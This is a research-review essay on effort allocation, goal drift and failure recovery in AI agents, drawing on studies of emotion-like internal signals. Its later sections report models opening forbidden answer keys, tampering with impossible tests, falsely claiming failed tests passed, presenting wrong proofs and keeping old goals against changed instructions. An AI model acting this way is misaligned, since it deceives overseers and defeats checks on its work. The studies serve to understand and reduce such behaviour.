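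The agents were less likely than people to abandon a running experiment. In the best human attempts, people cancelled about 11% of their experiments, compared with about 7% for Opus 5.5 and under 1% for GPT-6 Astra. Part of the difference may come from how models group their work. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, put several training runs into one experiment, so it rarely dropped an idea midway. GPT-6 Astra was still an estimated 1.6 times as efficient as the experts, although the confidence interval includes equal efficiency. The progress-signal theory predicts that agents will drop work that is going badly, but doing so seems to matter less when they choose well in the first place.

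Models could normally sit idle while an experiment ran, but in a modified harness Claude Opus 5.0 had to write 200,000 tokens before idling, unless the experiment finished sooner. With this change, it began to record numerical predictions and list the conditions under which it would cancel, and it cancelled 3.4 experiments per run instead of 1.25. Its efficiency rose by an estimated 38%, though chance could explain the gain. The change gave the model more time to deliberate rather than a stronger alarm, and the model used some of that time to set stopping rules for itself, which is metareasoning in words.

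Jaffe and Sherburn also withheld the scoring function on four tasks, leaving the models with no official measure of progress. Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times, although four tasks are too few to be confident about the size of the drop. In almost every run, the model built its own test set to replace the missing score. This supports Carver and Scheier's idea that an agent needs some measure of progress, but here the measure was a number the agent decided to compute, and there was no sign that it worked like affect.

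The models divided their effort between subgoals, but the study's rules required them to use the whole budget, so it can't show when a model would stop by itself.

Agents did much worse at choosing experiments in biology. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave them records from real laboratories up to a decision and asked for the next step. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each met about 41% of the criteria, which were based on what the laboratory had actually decided. Opus took a median of 35 minutes per task and Astra took 5, yet Opus didn't score higher, though the two ran in different harnesses. One-sentence hints showed that the agents had relevant knowledge they weren't using. Some of their answers may have been reasonable alternatives to the laboratory's choice. They also had to commit to an answer without trying anything, whereas the AI research tasks returned a score after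 each submission. Good allocation of effort in the AI research tasks may depend heavily on that fast feedback.

### Where coding agents spend their tokens

Coding agents tend to use more tokens on harder problems, but the relationship is weak. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ran eight models in the same harness, four times each, on 500 real software problems. It compared the tokens used with experts' estimates of how long each problem would take a developer. The rank correlation was 0.32, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement. About 7% of the problems that experts rated at under 15 minutes took more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour.

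That allocation isn't necessarily bad. According to metareasoning theory, effort should follow the expected gain for the agent, and a problem that is hard for people may be easy for a model that has seen something similar. Problems the agents can't solve are a better test. All the models failed on the same 100 problems and solved the same 230. GPT-5 used less than 500,000 extra tokens on the unsolved ones, while Kimi-K2, a Chinese model, used about 2 million extra. Some extra effort makes sense, because an agent has to find out that a problem is beyond it. But both models failed on the same problems, so a difference of at least four times looks more like a general tendency of each model than a response to its chance of success.

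The extra effort fits the first half of the progress-signal prediction, but there is less sign of the second half, the drop. When Bai and colleagues ranked each model's four runs on a problem by cost, accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off. In the most expensive runs, agents repeatedly viewed and edited the same files. A run can be expensive because it is going badly, so this doesn't prove that stopping sooner would have helped, but repeatedly rereading an unchanged file seems unlikely to help.

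Metareasoning also requires a reasonable estimate of how many tokens each subgoal will take. The researchers asked the models to inspect each problem and predict their token use before starting. The predictions had a correlation of at most 0.39 with actual use, and every model tended to guess too low. An agent that underestimated token use by half for every subgoal would still rank its subgoals correctly by value per token, but it would start more of them than it could finish. The models' errors varied between problems, which would make the ranking wrong as well.

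The clearest evidence that agents imitate human work habits comes from agents that had already finished their task. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (2026) describes agents that kept revising a program after seeing it pass every test, and others that did unrelated work instead of checking their solution. The agents could see all the tests and run them at any time. If only passing counts, another revision takes effort and gains nothing, so an agent using metareasoning would stop. Engineers, however, tidy up working code and write about it at length, and agents may have learned the habit from that writing. The evidence isn't conclusive, because an agent might also reasonably expect someone to read its code later. Under either explanation, a harness that ended the run once every test passed would prevent the extra revisions.

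How much an agent spends depends on the harness as well as the model. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) reports that the cost per completed feature varies about 2.5-fold between harnesses running the same model. It also describes a case where removing 38.4% of the tokens in tool output raised the bill by 6.8%, because the agent used extra turns to work out what was missing and read it again.

Some harnesses also determine what kind of work gets done. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) cites Salim and colleagues' study of ChatDev, which organises models into the phases of a software project, and where code review used 59.4% of the tokens. In Bai and colleagues' runs of Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the model chose its own steps, testing and verification took about 17% of the rounds. The two figures aren't directly comparable because one counts tokens and the other counts rounds.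 But if ChatDev's design requires a review, a model's judgement about how much checking is worthwhile can't explain its figure.

### Budgets and rushing

As a budget runs down, a metareasoning agent should become choosier about what it starts. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) tested 17 agents on long command-line tasks with a 90-minute limit. The average run lasted 88.9 minutes, so most runs probably ended because time ran out. Many agents took sensible individual steps but failed to sustain progress, check whether they had finished, or finish in time. The harness, rather than the agents, applied Simon's impatience rule by enforcing the time limit, and the agents showed little sign of planning around it.

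Rushing is the opposite fault, as when Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrapped up work too early near its context limit. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) induced rushing by stopping models partway through a mathematics or programming problem, inserting a request to answer faster, and letting them continue. Accuracy hardly changed on easy problems but fell by up to 30% on hard ones, where some models abandoned their reasoning within a few tokens and gave a wrong answer. The researchers call this "panic". Metareasoning predicts that an agent will think less when asked to hurry, because delay matters more, but the agent should cut least where more thinking is most likely to change the answer, and these models cut most there.

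Imitation explains the result better, since people who have to answer at once often guess. The experiment didn't test for an emotion-like state behind the "panic", and it covered single answers, not agents with several subgoals. When the instruction came 90% of the way through, some models wrote more than they would have without it, because they stopped to discuss it.

One way to avoid both faults is to have something other than the model allocate effort. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes software that records the task's progress, starts each subtask with a fresh context, and carries forward only results that pass an independent check. The software improved performance on three benchmarks and with different models. This result fits the first half of Simon's prediction, that an agent can do well on a queue of known jobs.

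### When the instructions change

The other half of the prediction concerns events not anticipated in the queue. Wu and colleagues also changed the problem while a model was reasoning about it, for example by correcting the range of scores a jury could award. Accuracy fell by up to 60% when the correction came late. Models often produced reasoning that questioned whether the correction was genuine, and continued with the old problem. Adding a sentence, written as if by the model, stating that it had verified the update removed the difficulty on easier mathematics problems and reduced it on harder ones.

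In these failures, the software had already stopped the model and shown it the correction, but the model didn't give the correction priority over what it was already doing. This supports Simon's view that an agent needs some way to prioritize new information, but the remedy was a sentence of text, which is very different from an emotion.

Web agents face the same difficulty over many actions. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 165 tasks on simulated websites. About 60% of the way through each task, a message from the user added, corrected or withdrew a requirement. When the message added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on about 50% of the tasks within ten more actions and 55% within thirty. The three models with downloadable weights reached 23% to 30%. Agents that never received a needed correction almost always failed, so the messages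 did change what agents did. However, the main comparison doesn't include agents that had the full instructions from the start, so it's hard to tell whether agents had trouble with switching or with the task itself.

Some of the extra effort was wasted. On tasks that Claude Haiku 4.5 failed both with and without the added requirement, the message led it to write an average of 2,624 more tokens. For Opus, the increase was 351 tokens. As with the unsolved coding problems, effort rose when things went badly and didn't drop in time.

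In both studies, outside software delivered the interruption and the model only had to respond. The new information always concerned the current task and had no deadline of its own, so neither study tests whether an agent would leave one task for a more urgent one.

### Drifting to another goal

An agent also needs to resist distractions. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had models manage a simulated share portfolio with a goal such as minimising carbon emissions. In some runs, the agent received emails and news stories promoting a competing goal, such as profit. In others, it first had to pursue profit as a temporary subgoal and then return to cutting emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept to its goal almost perfectly over more than 100,000 tokens, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a temporary phase of only 16 steps. Agents failed to sell shares they had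 bought for the old subgoal more often than they bought unsuitable new ones.

To find the cause, the researchers replaced the temporary phase with an equally long message that repeated a single token. Most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the original instructions wasn't the main problem. When they instead replaced the agent's past responses with random text, drift increased with the number of such responses. The agents seem to have been continuing the pattern in their own record, although most of the correlations behind this conclusion weren't statistically significant. If so, they were imitating their own recent behaviour more than how people work.

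Newer models are better at sticking to their goals under pressure, but they can still copy earlier behavior that conflicts with those goals. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the trading experiment and found almost no drift over 30 steps in any model except GPT-4o mini. But when other models took over a simulation in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, several continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 was consistently resistant across the trading experiments. In another test, a model pursued profit for 15 steps before the researchers changed its system prompt (its standing instructions) to demand lower emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit. Sonnet 4.5 usually switched when it could reason before acting, which suggests that deliberation can stop a model from copying its earlier behavior.

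The agent kept pursuing the old goal after the reason for it had gone, even against a direct instruction. Persistence and resistance to override were two of the features that make a signal more like an emotion. Here a text record may produce both without a lasting internal state. Anyone who finds these features in an agent's behaviour therefore has to check whether they remain when the record changes.

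Copying doesn't explain every case. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) describes agents that had to add features to a program while obeying a constraint in the system prompt. They broke the constraint much more often when it went against values such as security and privacy than when it favoured them. The model had evidently learned a ranking of goals in training that differed from the one in the system prompt. This is the closest any of these studies comes to showing a model setting its own priorities. But a fixed preference for security would be enough to explain the result, whether or not anything like an emotion enforced that preference.

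### One task, step by step

An agent can stop or switch for several reasons that look the same from outside. The table labels each stop or switch in an imagined run of the payment migration.

| Step | What happens | Label | What decided it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent opens the refund module, the first item on its list | Plan step | The model, following a list in the harness |
| 2 | The refund tests pass, and it moves to the failing payment test | Achievement | The model |
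| 3 | It checks three explanations, none fits, and it starts the documentation | Discouragement | The model |
| 4 | A message reports that a customer paid twice, and it returns to the payment test | Interrupt | The harness delivers the message and the model switches |
| 5 | It blocks duplicate charges without finding their cause, and stops there | Satisficing | The model |
| 6 | It goes back to the documentation | Plan step | The model |
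| 7 | The tokens run out with one page unwritten | Impatience | The harness |

Step 3 is the hardest to label. It was impatience if the agent left the test because it had used 20,000 tokens, but a plan step if the agent compared the two jobs and judged the documentation a better use of its tokens. Researchers could find out by rerunning the task with a larger token allowance for the test. An impatient agent would stay longer, while a discouraged one would still leave after the third explanation. An agent that was comparing the two jobs would stay if the test became valuable enough.

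Real records are less varied. Bai and colleagues describe six rounds from a run in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 fixed a bug in Astropy, a software library for astronomers. The agent planned in round 1, read a test file and reproduced the bug in round 10, wrote a debugging script in round 17, ran tests in rounds 23 and 28, and summarised its fix in round 31. In these rounds, it worked through the steps of a plan and then achieved its goal. It had a single bug to fix and received no messages, so it had no reason to rank goals and nothing to interrupt it.

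### The missing experiment

Menon and colleagues came closest to testing urgency with a simulated emergency room. The agent has instructions to put insured patients first, but critically ill patients have a 20% chance of dying at each step, or 49% over three steps. Moving a dying uninsured patient ahead of a healthier insured one counts as drift, although in Simon's theory it would be an interrupt working as it should. Because responding to the emergency means disobeying the instructions, the design can't show whether an agent that leaves the dying patient waiting has failed to notice the urgency or is obeying.

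A clearer experiment would make both jobs part of the assignment. Suppose the migration is worth 10 points and takes ten steps. After step 5, the agent learns that a security certificate needs replacing, which is worth 6 points and takes four steps. If the certificate expires after step 12, an agent that finishes the migration first is too late and earns 10 points, while one that switches immediately earns 16. If it expires after step 20, either order earns 16. Researchers could vary four things:

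- Deadline and wording: the news could sound calm or alarming with either deadline. Interrupt theory and metareasoning predict that the agent switches when the deadline is close. Imitation predicts that it switches when the message sounds alarming.
- Value: the certificate could be worth only 1 point, with a 2-point charge for switching. An interrupt triggered by urgency alone would still switch, and a metareasoning agent wouldn't.
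- Progress: the migration could be ahead of schedule or behind. Carver and Scheier's theory predicts that an agent that is ahead will turn to other work more readily.
- Notice: the harness could announce the problem, or the expiry date could appear in a file that the agent reads for another reason. Only the second version tests whether the model can notice urgency without help.

None of the studies of effort, interruption and drift described here combined these variations with measurements inside the model. Researchers could record the "desperate" vector and the value axis at every step. They could then check whether either changes before the agent switches subgoals, and whether it responds to the deadline or only to the tone. They could also steer the agent away from "desperate" when the deadline is close, towards it when the deadline is distant, and with equal strength in a random direction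 as a control. Outside researchers would need a model with downloadable weights that is good enough to do the work.

Suppose the agent misses the close deadline when steered away from "desperate", but not when steered in a random direction. Suppose also that, while steered away from "desperate", it can still state the deadline and complete either job when that is its only task. These results would be good evidence that the state helps set the agent's priorities. To test whether the agent needs the state, researchers would keep steering it away from "desperate" and let a scheduler in the harness choose the order of the jobs. If the agent then earned its 16 points again, ordinary software would have replaced whatever the state contributed.

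## What agents do after repeated failure

When an attempt fails, an agent can try again, change its approach, ask for help, cut corners or give up. In Carver and Scheier's theory, affect governs this choice. Slow progress first makes an agent try harder and then withdraw.

Much of what agents do after an error looks like ordinary troubleshooting. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a test of agents that operate business software, lists 14 recovery strategies. An agent may repeat an action, correct a value, switch tools, go back for missing information or drop its approach. The list describes behaviour, so any item on it could come from an emotion-like state or from a simple rule.

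### Giving up too early or too late

Agents sometimes stop too early and sometimes persist too long. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent assigned a whole research project. After four turns and about 65 seconds, it had a hypothesis but no experiment, and it announced that it was stopping and ready for its next instruction. It hadn't met any failure, so frustration can't explain why it stopped. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) found that models kept reasoning about number puzzles they couldn't solve, even when their instructions encouraged them to admit that they couldn't.

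In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) gave 13 models the same error feedback in different places in the conversation. The placement affected whether a model retried, corrected its mistake or stopped, so any sense of failure guiding these models would depend partly on where the feedback appears. Llama models had a strong tendency to stop when the researchers removed the failed exchange from the conversation history. Keeping the exchange and putting the feedback in a new user message avoided this.

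Software outside the model can also manage recovery. *Wink* (2026) describes a system that sends corrections to coding agents when they misbehave. Breaking an infinite loop was the most common kind of recovery (39%). When agents didn't recover, it was most often because they ignored the correction (37%) or quit early (22%).

*Repeating Work Can Lower Energy per Successful Goal in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a program that chooses between restarting, resuming and rolling back after a failure. For each type of failure, the program estimates how often each method works and how uncertain that estimate is, so it adapts without anything that resembles frustration. After a malformed reply early in a task, for example, restarting succeeded in 28 of 30 runs and used 1,319 joules per success, while resuming succeeded in 22 and used 1,914.

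### Gemma's distress

Some models express something like despair. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave models a task and then rejected every answer, often with a message as mild as "No, that's not right. Try again." Many of the tasks were number puzzles with no solution. Another model scored the frustration in each reply from 0 to 10. Over eight turns, the average score of Google's Gemma 3 27B rose from 1.5 to 5.5, and more than 70% of its eight-turn conversations scored 5 or higher. For models outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families, fewer than 1% of conversations scored that high.

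To find out where the distress came from, the researchers had models from three families continue the same half-written replies before and after their training as assistants. Before that training, all three expressed similar amounts of distress. The training increased it in Gemma and reduced it in Qwen and OLMo. Models apparently learn the language of frustration from human text, and developers' later choices affect how much of it they express.

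The frustration was easy to train away. The researchers collected 280 pairs of replies to number puzzles, one frustrated and one calm, and trained Gemma to prefer the calm one. The share of replies scoring 5 or higher for frustration fell from 35% to 0.3%, and the change carried over to other kinds of question. Signs of negative emotion in the model's middle layers also fell, so the training probably changed more than the wording of Gemma's replies. Its scores in mathematics, science and reasoning didn't drop.

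This is good evidence that Gemma doesn't need distress to solve problems, but weaker evidence about recovery, because Gemma isn't repeatedly told it is wrong in those benchmarks. The training also didn't teach Gemma to calm down. When the researchers had Gemma continue a partly written, extremely distressed reply, 38% of its continuations still scored at least 5.

Soligo and colleagues mostly saw models criticize themselves rather than change what they did. One exception was Gemini Flash, which said it would no longer respond to messages like "Wrong". Testing whether rejection leads to worse conduct required a separate experiment.

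### Rejection and the forbidden answer key

Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, ran that experiment on the same Gemma model. In 72 scenarios, they gave it up to seven rejections, or the same number of neutral replies, and then a chance to misbehave. Depending on the scenario, it could claim to have solved an impossible puzzle, open a forbidden answer key, agree with a false statement or quit.

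Gemma misbehaved 49% of the time after seven neutral turns and 65% of the time after seven rejections. Almost all of the increase came from opening the answer key, which it did 38 percentage points more often. In one run, it wrote that it had "exhausted all logical approaches" and would now read the key. Rejection had little overall effect on how often Gemma quit.

The conversations were equally long, so length alone doesn't explain the difference. But an agent without emotion could behave the same way. Suppose it gains 10 points for a correct answer and loses 6 for breaking the rule, so opening the key is worth 4. If it estimates that an honest attempt has a 50% chance of success, the attempt is worth 5, and the agent stays honest. If seven rejections lower that estimate to 10%, an honest attempt is worth only 1, and the agent opens the key.

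Jhaveri and colleagues trained probes to detect frustration and desperation inside the model, using unrelated accounts of setbacks that involved no misbehaviour. Each standard deviation increase in either probe's reading was associated with about 31% higher odds that Gemma would misbehave, even after accounting for the number of rejections. That would raise a 50% chance to about 57%. The frustration that another model detected in Gemma's replies didn't predict misbehaviour, so someone who monitored only the tone of its writing would miss the warning.

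The probes might still be detecting Gemma's estimate of its chances, which can differ between two conversations with the same number of rejections. Steering is a better test of cause, and it did not reproduce the effect here. Steering Gemma towards desperation changed its misbehaviour rate by −0.040, while equally strong steering in a random direction changed the rate by −0.042. Jhaveri and colleagues used small doses, so they treat this as only weak evidence against a causal role. Gemma may also be a poor model for the test, since it was one of two models in which Berg and Kaiser found no clear effect of hidden valence. But in Claude, steering towards "desperate" had made cheating much more common.

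The signs of frustration didn't form one coherent state either. Judged frustration rose most, from 0.33 to 4.58, when users rejected Gemma's answers to ordinary requests, but the desperation probe's reading rose most when Gemma talked to a distressed user who hadn't rejected anything. After an unrelated question about a refrigerator, judged frustration disappeared, but Gemma still reported more negative feelings on a questionnaire. Rejection also didn't make Gemma worse at correcting arithmetic, which a broad emotional disturbance might have done.

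### Less frustration, fewer corrections

Jhaveri and colleagues then trained several versions of Gemma to respond better to failure. They gave each version the same conversations, in which the original model had written the replies during seven rejections, so a trained version couldn't do better just because its own earlier replies had been calmer. The table shows each version's change from the original model in percentage points. "Error review" means the training included 1,500 examples of finding and fixing a planted mistake.

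| Training | Misbehaviour after rejection | Extra misbehaviour caused by rejection | Wrong steps repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm solutions with error review | −18.5 | −3.8 | +3.3 to +5.5 |
| Neutral solutions with error review | −16.3 | +2.0 | About the same |
| Calm solutions without error review | −11.7 | +2.6 | −2.0 to −3.2 |
| Joyful character | −29.2 | −12.5 | −5.2 |
| Documents presenting failure as normal | −39.1 | −18.7 | −22.7 |

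The first three kinds of training improved Gemma's behaviour about as much after neutral conversations as after rejection. Only the last two clearly reduced the extra misbehaviour that rejection caused, and both made Gemma worse at correcting errors. The joyful version caught 24.5% of planted mistakes, compared with 40.5% for the original.

One explanation is that the same signal leads a model to the answer key and helps it detect errors, so weakening the signal affects both. But the version trained on documents also flagged 21% of correct solutions for fixing, compared with 10% for the original, and a weaker error signal should produce fewer false alarms. The training may instead have damaged the model's judgement. It is hard to tell, because Jhaveri and colleagues trained each of these two versions only once.

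In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) found clearer evidence of a trade-off in another model, Qwen3.6-27B. They had it write stories about everyday tasks going well or badly, without emotional words, and used the difference in its activations between the two kinds of story as a measure of "task badness". The measure rose with the number of failures mentioned in a sentence, up to about ten, but not with the number of seconds mentioned in the same sentence.

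The researchers then gave Qwen programming tasks with contradictory tests that no honest solution could pass. Task badness rose over the ten turns before the model tampered with a test, then fell almost to its level on solvable tasks. In runs where the model failed without tampering, task badness stayed high.

On one task, Qwen cheated 97% of the time without steering. Subtracting a moderate amount of task badness reduced this to 39%, a larger reduction than subtracting desperation produced. The model still recognised that the tests were impossible, but when it didn't cheat, it kept submitting honest fixes until it ran out of submissions. Doubling the amount subtracted ended the cheating, but in 13 of 20 runs the model repeatedly reported that failed tests had passed.

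A sensible agent would have stopped and reported that the tests contradicted each other, but the moderate dose mostly replaced cheating with futile persistence. This fits the idea that a failure signal pushes an agent to abandon what it is doing without determining what it does instead. However, reaching a particular signal level isn't enough to cause cheating, since 73% of the runs without cheating also reached the level at which other runs cheated. The signal's natural rise before a cheat was also only about a tenth the size of the moderate dose. In GPT-OSS-20B, the signal was as high in honest failures as in cheating runs.

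### Desperation, or having no way forward?

A direction made from stories without emotional words influenced cheating more than desperation did. This fits Peiris's argument in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) that emotion vectors may reflect how a model represents its situation, which overlaps with emotion because people describe situations in emotional language. In one case Peiris discusses, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview tried to prove something unprovable. The "desperate" vector rose during the model's honest attempts and fell when it settled on a trivial trick. The vector rose again briefly when the model doubted the trick, then fell as "hopeful" and "satisfied" rose and the model presented a wrong proof. Peiris interprets the vectors as tracking whether the model had a way forward.

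People are often satisfied with wrong answers that they believe are right, so satisfaction with a wrong proof is not hard to explain if the vectors represent emotions, as Peiris thinks it is. The alternative reading is still plausible, though. The signal would be useful on that reading too, because an agent that can tell it has run out of options has a good reason to change its approach, whether or not it also represents this as bad.

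Negative states don't always make conduct worse. Peiris cites other tests of the same model in which positive emotion vectors made destructive actions more common, while negative ones made the model pause to reason.

### Are these states a useful guide to effort?

Jhaveri and colleagues argue that developers shouldn't try to train welfare-like states away. Long tasks involve many setbacks, and after each one an agent has to decide whether to continue, so it needs to track how well it is doing. Following Carver and Scheier, they treat frustration and discouragement as signals that help people make this decision, and they think such states are more sensitive to context than fixed procedures. They add that models will probably acquire these states even if an unemotional method would work better, because human writing about pursuing goals is usually emotional.

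The first claim is a good argument for tracking progress, but fixed rules aren't the only alternative to welfare-like states. Metareasoning would let an agent try longer when a bug matters more, and the program that chooses between restarting and resuming learns from experience, so both respond to context. To show that welfare-like states are better guides, Jhaveri and colleagues would have to compare them with methods like these. The second claim is a version of the inheritance reading, and the evidence from Gemma supports it.

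It is also unclear whether anyone can measure such states. In *Position* (2026), Xiao, Dai and colleagues argue that developers shape both a model and the signs of its welfare, so ordinary training can create or remove the evidence. They cite a study in which training a model on about 600 questions and answers claiming consciousness also shifted 20 kinds of preference that the examples never mentioned. Agreement between several measures wouldn't be enough, because training can change them all at once, whereas a person can't alter their hormones, brain activity and behaviour to give the same false impression. Errors in welfare tests are also harder to discover than errors in safety tests, because a missed danger eventually hurts someone and no comparable event reveals a wrong welfare result.

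Jhaveri and colleagues reply that functional welfare only has to explain behaviour. They propose three tests: whether different measures change together, whether the state predicts behaviour outside the setting that produced it, and whether a trained model still differs from the original when both continue the same conversation. They report that Gemma only partly passed the first two tests and that the trained versions passed the third.

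The reply works for the question of what an agent needs. Anyone can check whether Gemma opened the answer key, so a probe meant to predict this can be proved wrong. Xiao and colleagues anticipate a similar reply and say that harmful behaviour reveals only the consequences of a design choice. That may be right about moral status, but a designed state can still guide behaviour, as a thermostat's setting does.

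Their warning about agreement between measures is harder to answer. Soligo and colleagues changed both what Gemma expressed and what its middle layers represented by training it on only 280 pairs of replies. If such training also reduces misbehaviour, the lower frustration may not be the reason.

### Choosing the next step from an emotion reading

*Emotion2Skill* (Lin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) makes the best case that affect-like signals can help an agent recover from failure. Its agent has a library of skills, which are written procedures for jobs such as heating an object. Before each choice of skill, software reads 27 emotion directions inside the model. A small network turns the reading into one of 12 descriptions, such as "Confusion/uncertainty; current strategy may fail", with a confidence score. If the score is at least 0.3, the software adds the description to the prompt the model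 uses to pick a skill. The software also uses sudden changes in the readings to find where failed runs went wrong, so that the model can rewrite its skills.

In one example, the agent has to heat a mug in a microwave. The reading before it acts is "nervous", so it examines the microwave, finds the door closed and opens it. Without the reading, it tries to heat the mug immediately, fails and gets stuck in a loop.

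The table gives success rates for Qwen3-8B on simulated household tasks and an online shop. MASA uses the same skill library but chooses from text alone, and Trace2Skill learns skills from records of earlier runs.

| Method | Heating tasks | All household tasks | Shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model without skills | 9.6% | 21.9% | 2.8% |
| MASA | 48.9% | 43.3% | 27.1% |
| Trace2Skill | 32.3% | 47.4% | 30.2% |
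| Emotion2Skill | 57.8% | 53.1% | 33.3% |
| General internal signal | Not reported | 32.8% | 20.3% |
| Shuffled emotion readings | Not reported | 24.2% | 7.8% |

Most of the jump from 9.6% to 57.8% on heating tasks doesn't come from emotion. MASA reached 48.9% without any internal signal. In Lin and colleagues' breakdown, a version that rewrote its skills using only the results of each run accounts for 31.4 points of a 47.3-point gain. Across all household tasks, their method leads Trace2Skill by 5.7 points, or about eight of the 134 test tasks. With a confidence threshold of 0.1 or 0.6 instead of 0.3, its success rate falls to about 43%, below Trace2Skill's.

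To test whether emotion was special, Lin and colleagues replaced the emotion readings with the 27 patterns that accounted for the most variation in the model's activations. This general signal did much worse, but the comparison is weak because patterns that vary a lot may have nothing to do with success. The signal even did worse than MASA, so it was probably giving the agent misleading descriptions. A signal of how the task is going, such as task badness or the value axis, would be a fairer comparison. Lin and colleagues leave open whether other learned signals would work as well as the emotion readings.

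The mug example also suggests that the emotion-like state didn't guide the agent by itself. If nervousness had already made the model check the door, the software wouldn't have needed to put the nervousness into words. Once the rewritten skill included an instruction to check whether the appliance was open, the agent could avoid that mistake without the nervous reading.

### Help or harm?

Training can remove Gemma's expressed distress without reducing the model's measured abilities, which suggests the distress is mostly a by-product of failure. Internal signals of failure, by contrast, can help an agent notice a mistake or choose a better skill, though in Qwen they also make cheating more likely. There is no good evidence yet that such a signal has to be emotional to help.

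Whether a failure signal makes an agent behave worse may depend on what else the agent can do. Suppose the coding agent's payment test has failed seven times, and the agent can keep trying, delete the test or ask a person. Researchers could compare the unmodified agent with one whose task badness was moderately reduced, testing both with and without the option to ask. If the unmodified agent deletes the test in 60% of runs when it can't ask, but in only 10% when it can, the signal is probably a general push to abandon a failing approach, and developers could make it useful by providing a better alternative. If the agent still deletes the test in 60% of runs when it can ask, the signal is pushing it towards the shortcut itself.

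Researchers would need to count finished tasks as well as calmer replies or corrected steps. *When to Intervene?* (2026) found that agents that fully recovered from an error completed more tasks, while those that recovered only partly did about as well as those that didn't recover at all.

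## Whether emotion limits the goals an intelligent system can have

If a capable agent needs something like emotion to manage its work, those states might come with certain goals. Frightened people want to be safe, and people who feel affection want others to do well. Perhaps, then, no capable agent could care only about paperclips. That would contradict the orthogonality thesis, which is one of the main reasons to worry that a very intelligent AI could have goals that are terrible for people.

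### What the thesis claims

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that how intelligent a system is puts hardly any limit on what it ultimately wants. A brilliant system and a dim one could each have more or less any final goal. An extremely intelligent system might want only to calculate the digits of pi, or to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out how to reach an end, whether or not the end is sensible. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pain unless it falls on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. This preference may be irrational, but he could still be very good at planning around it, for example by getting all his operations scheduled for Tuesdays.

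The "more or less" in Bostrom's thesis allows for a few exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold complicated goals. A goal also has to be connected to a system's decisions before the system can be said to have it, and that connection may take some intelligence. An intelligent agent that can modify itself and has a strong desire to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom adds that the thesis is about logical possibility, so a possible combination of intelligence and goals might still be very hard to build.

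Hume's view that beliefs alone can't motivate anyone would support the orthogonality thesis, because greater intelligence alone would then never change what an agent wants. But Bostrom thinks the thesis could survive even if Hume was wrong. An agent might have other desires strong enough to outweigh whatever its beliefs motivated it to do. It might be highly intelligent without ever forming the beliefs that would motivate it. Or it might work so differently from a person that it had nothing we would recognise as beliefs or desires. This last possibility is also a problem for anyone who draws conclusions about every possible agent from human emotion.

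### The argument from emotion

The argument against the thesis goes like this:

1. An agent that pursues goals has to set priorities.
2. Setting priorities requires emotion.
3. Emotions have particular contents, such as self-preservation or care for others.
4. Therefore, capable agents can't have just any final goal.

Premise 1 is true of nearly any agent with limited time. Even an agent with a single final goal has subgoals that compete for attention. An agent with a fixed list of steps is an exception, but it wouldn't be very capable in an unpredictable world.

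Premise 2 is much weaker, since schedulers and metareasoning can set priorities without emotion. The best argument for it is that a broad, lasting signal helps an agent that is short of time. Because that argument is about what works well in practice, it could show at most that some goals are harder to combine with high capability.

Even if we grant premise 2, the theories that support it don't establish premise 3, because the two premises use "emotion" in different senses. In premise 2 it has to mean a function, such as interrupting one activity for another, while in premise 3 it means particular emotions that people and animals have, such as fear, which Scarantino thinks has a built-in goal of safety. If the word means fear and affection in both premises, premise 2 becomes the claim that nothing can set priorities without fear and affection, which Simon's interrupt theory doesn't support.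 If it means the function in both, premise 3 needs a separate argument.

### Changing only the goal

Beaudoin and Sloman distinguish goals that matter because they serve a larger goal from goals that matter to the agent in themselves, but their definition of importance doesn't determine what those goals are. Their robot nursemaid, for example, prefers to help older, faster and healthier babies, other things being equal, because they specified that preference.

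A smaller agent makes it easier to see that the machinery doesn't depend on the goal. Suppose each of its jobs takes two steps, and a new job's insistence is its importance divided by the number of steps left before its deadline. While busy, the agent switches to a new job only if that job's insistence is at least 3. Its progress signal is the number of jobs it finishes in an hour minus the four it expects to finish. One copy of the agent is a nurse that keeps robot babies charged, and the other counts boxes of paperclips before a lorry takes them away.

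| | Nurse | Paperclip counter |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of a baby with a failing battery | 10 | 0 |
| Importance of an uncounted box | 0 | 10 |
| Five steps before it is too late | Baby scores 2, so the nurse carries on | Box scores 2, so the counter carries on |
| Three steps before it is too late | Baby scores 3.3, so the nurse switches | Box scores 3.3, so the counter switches |
| Two jobs finished in an hour | Signal of −2, so it tries harder | Signal of −2, so it tries harder |

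The only difference between the two programs is the importance they give to babies and boxes. If a baby's battery is about to fail next to the agent that counts paperclips, the baby scores 0 and the agent goes on counting, even though its interrupt system is working correctly.

Making the signal more like an emotion doesn't change this. The counter could have a state that makes it check for other uncounted boxes, lasts for ten steps and resists being switched off, which would be something like anxiety about boxes. Experiments on language models also suggest that such states can attach to arbitrary things. In Han and colleagues' maze, a representation of things going well became attached to reaching an emoji tile.

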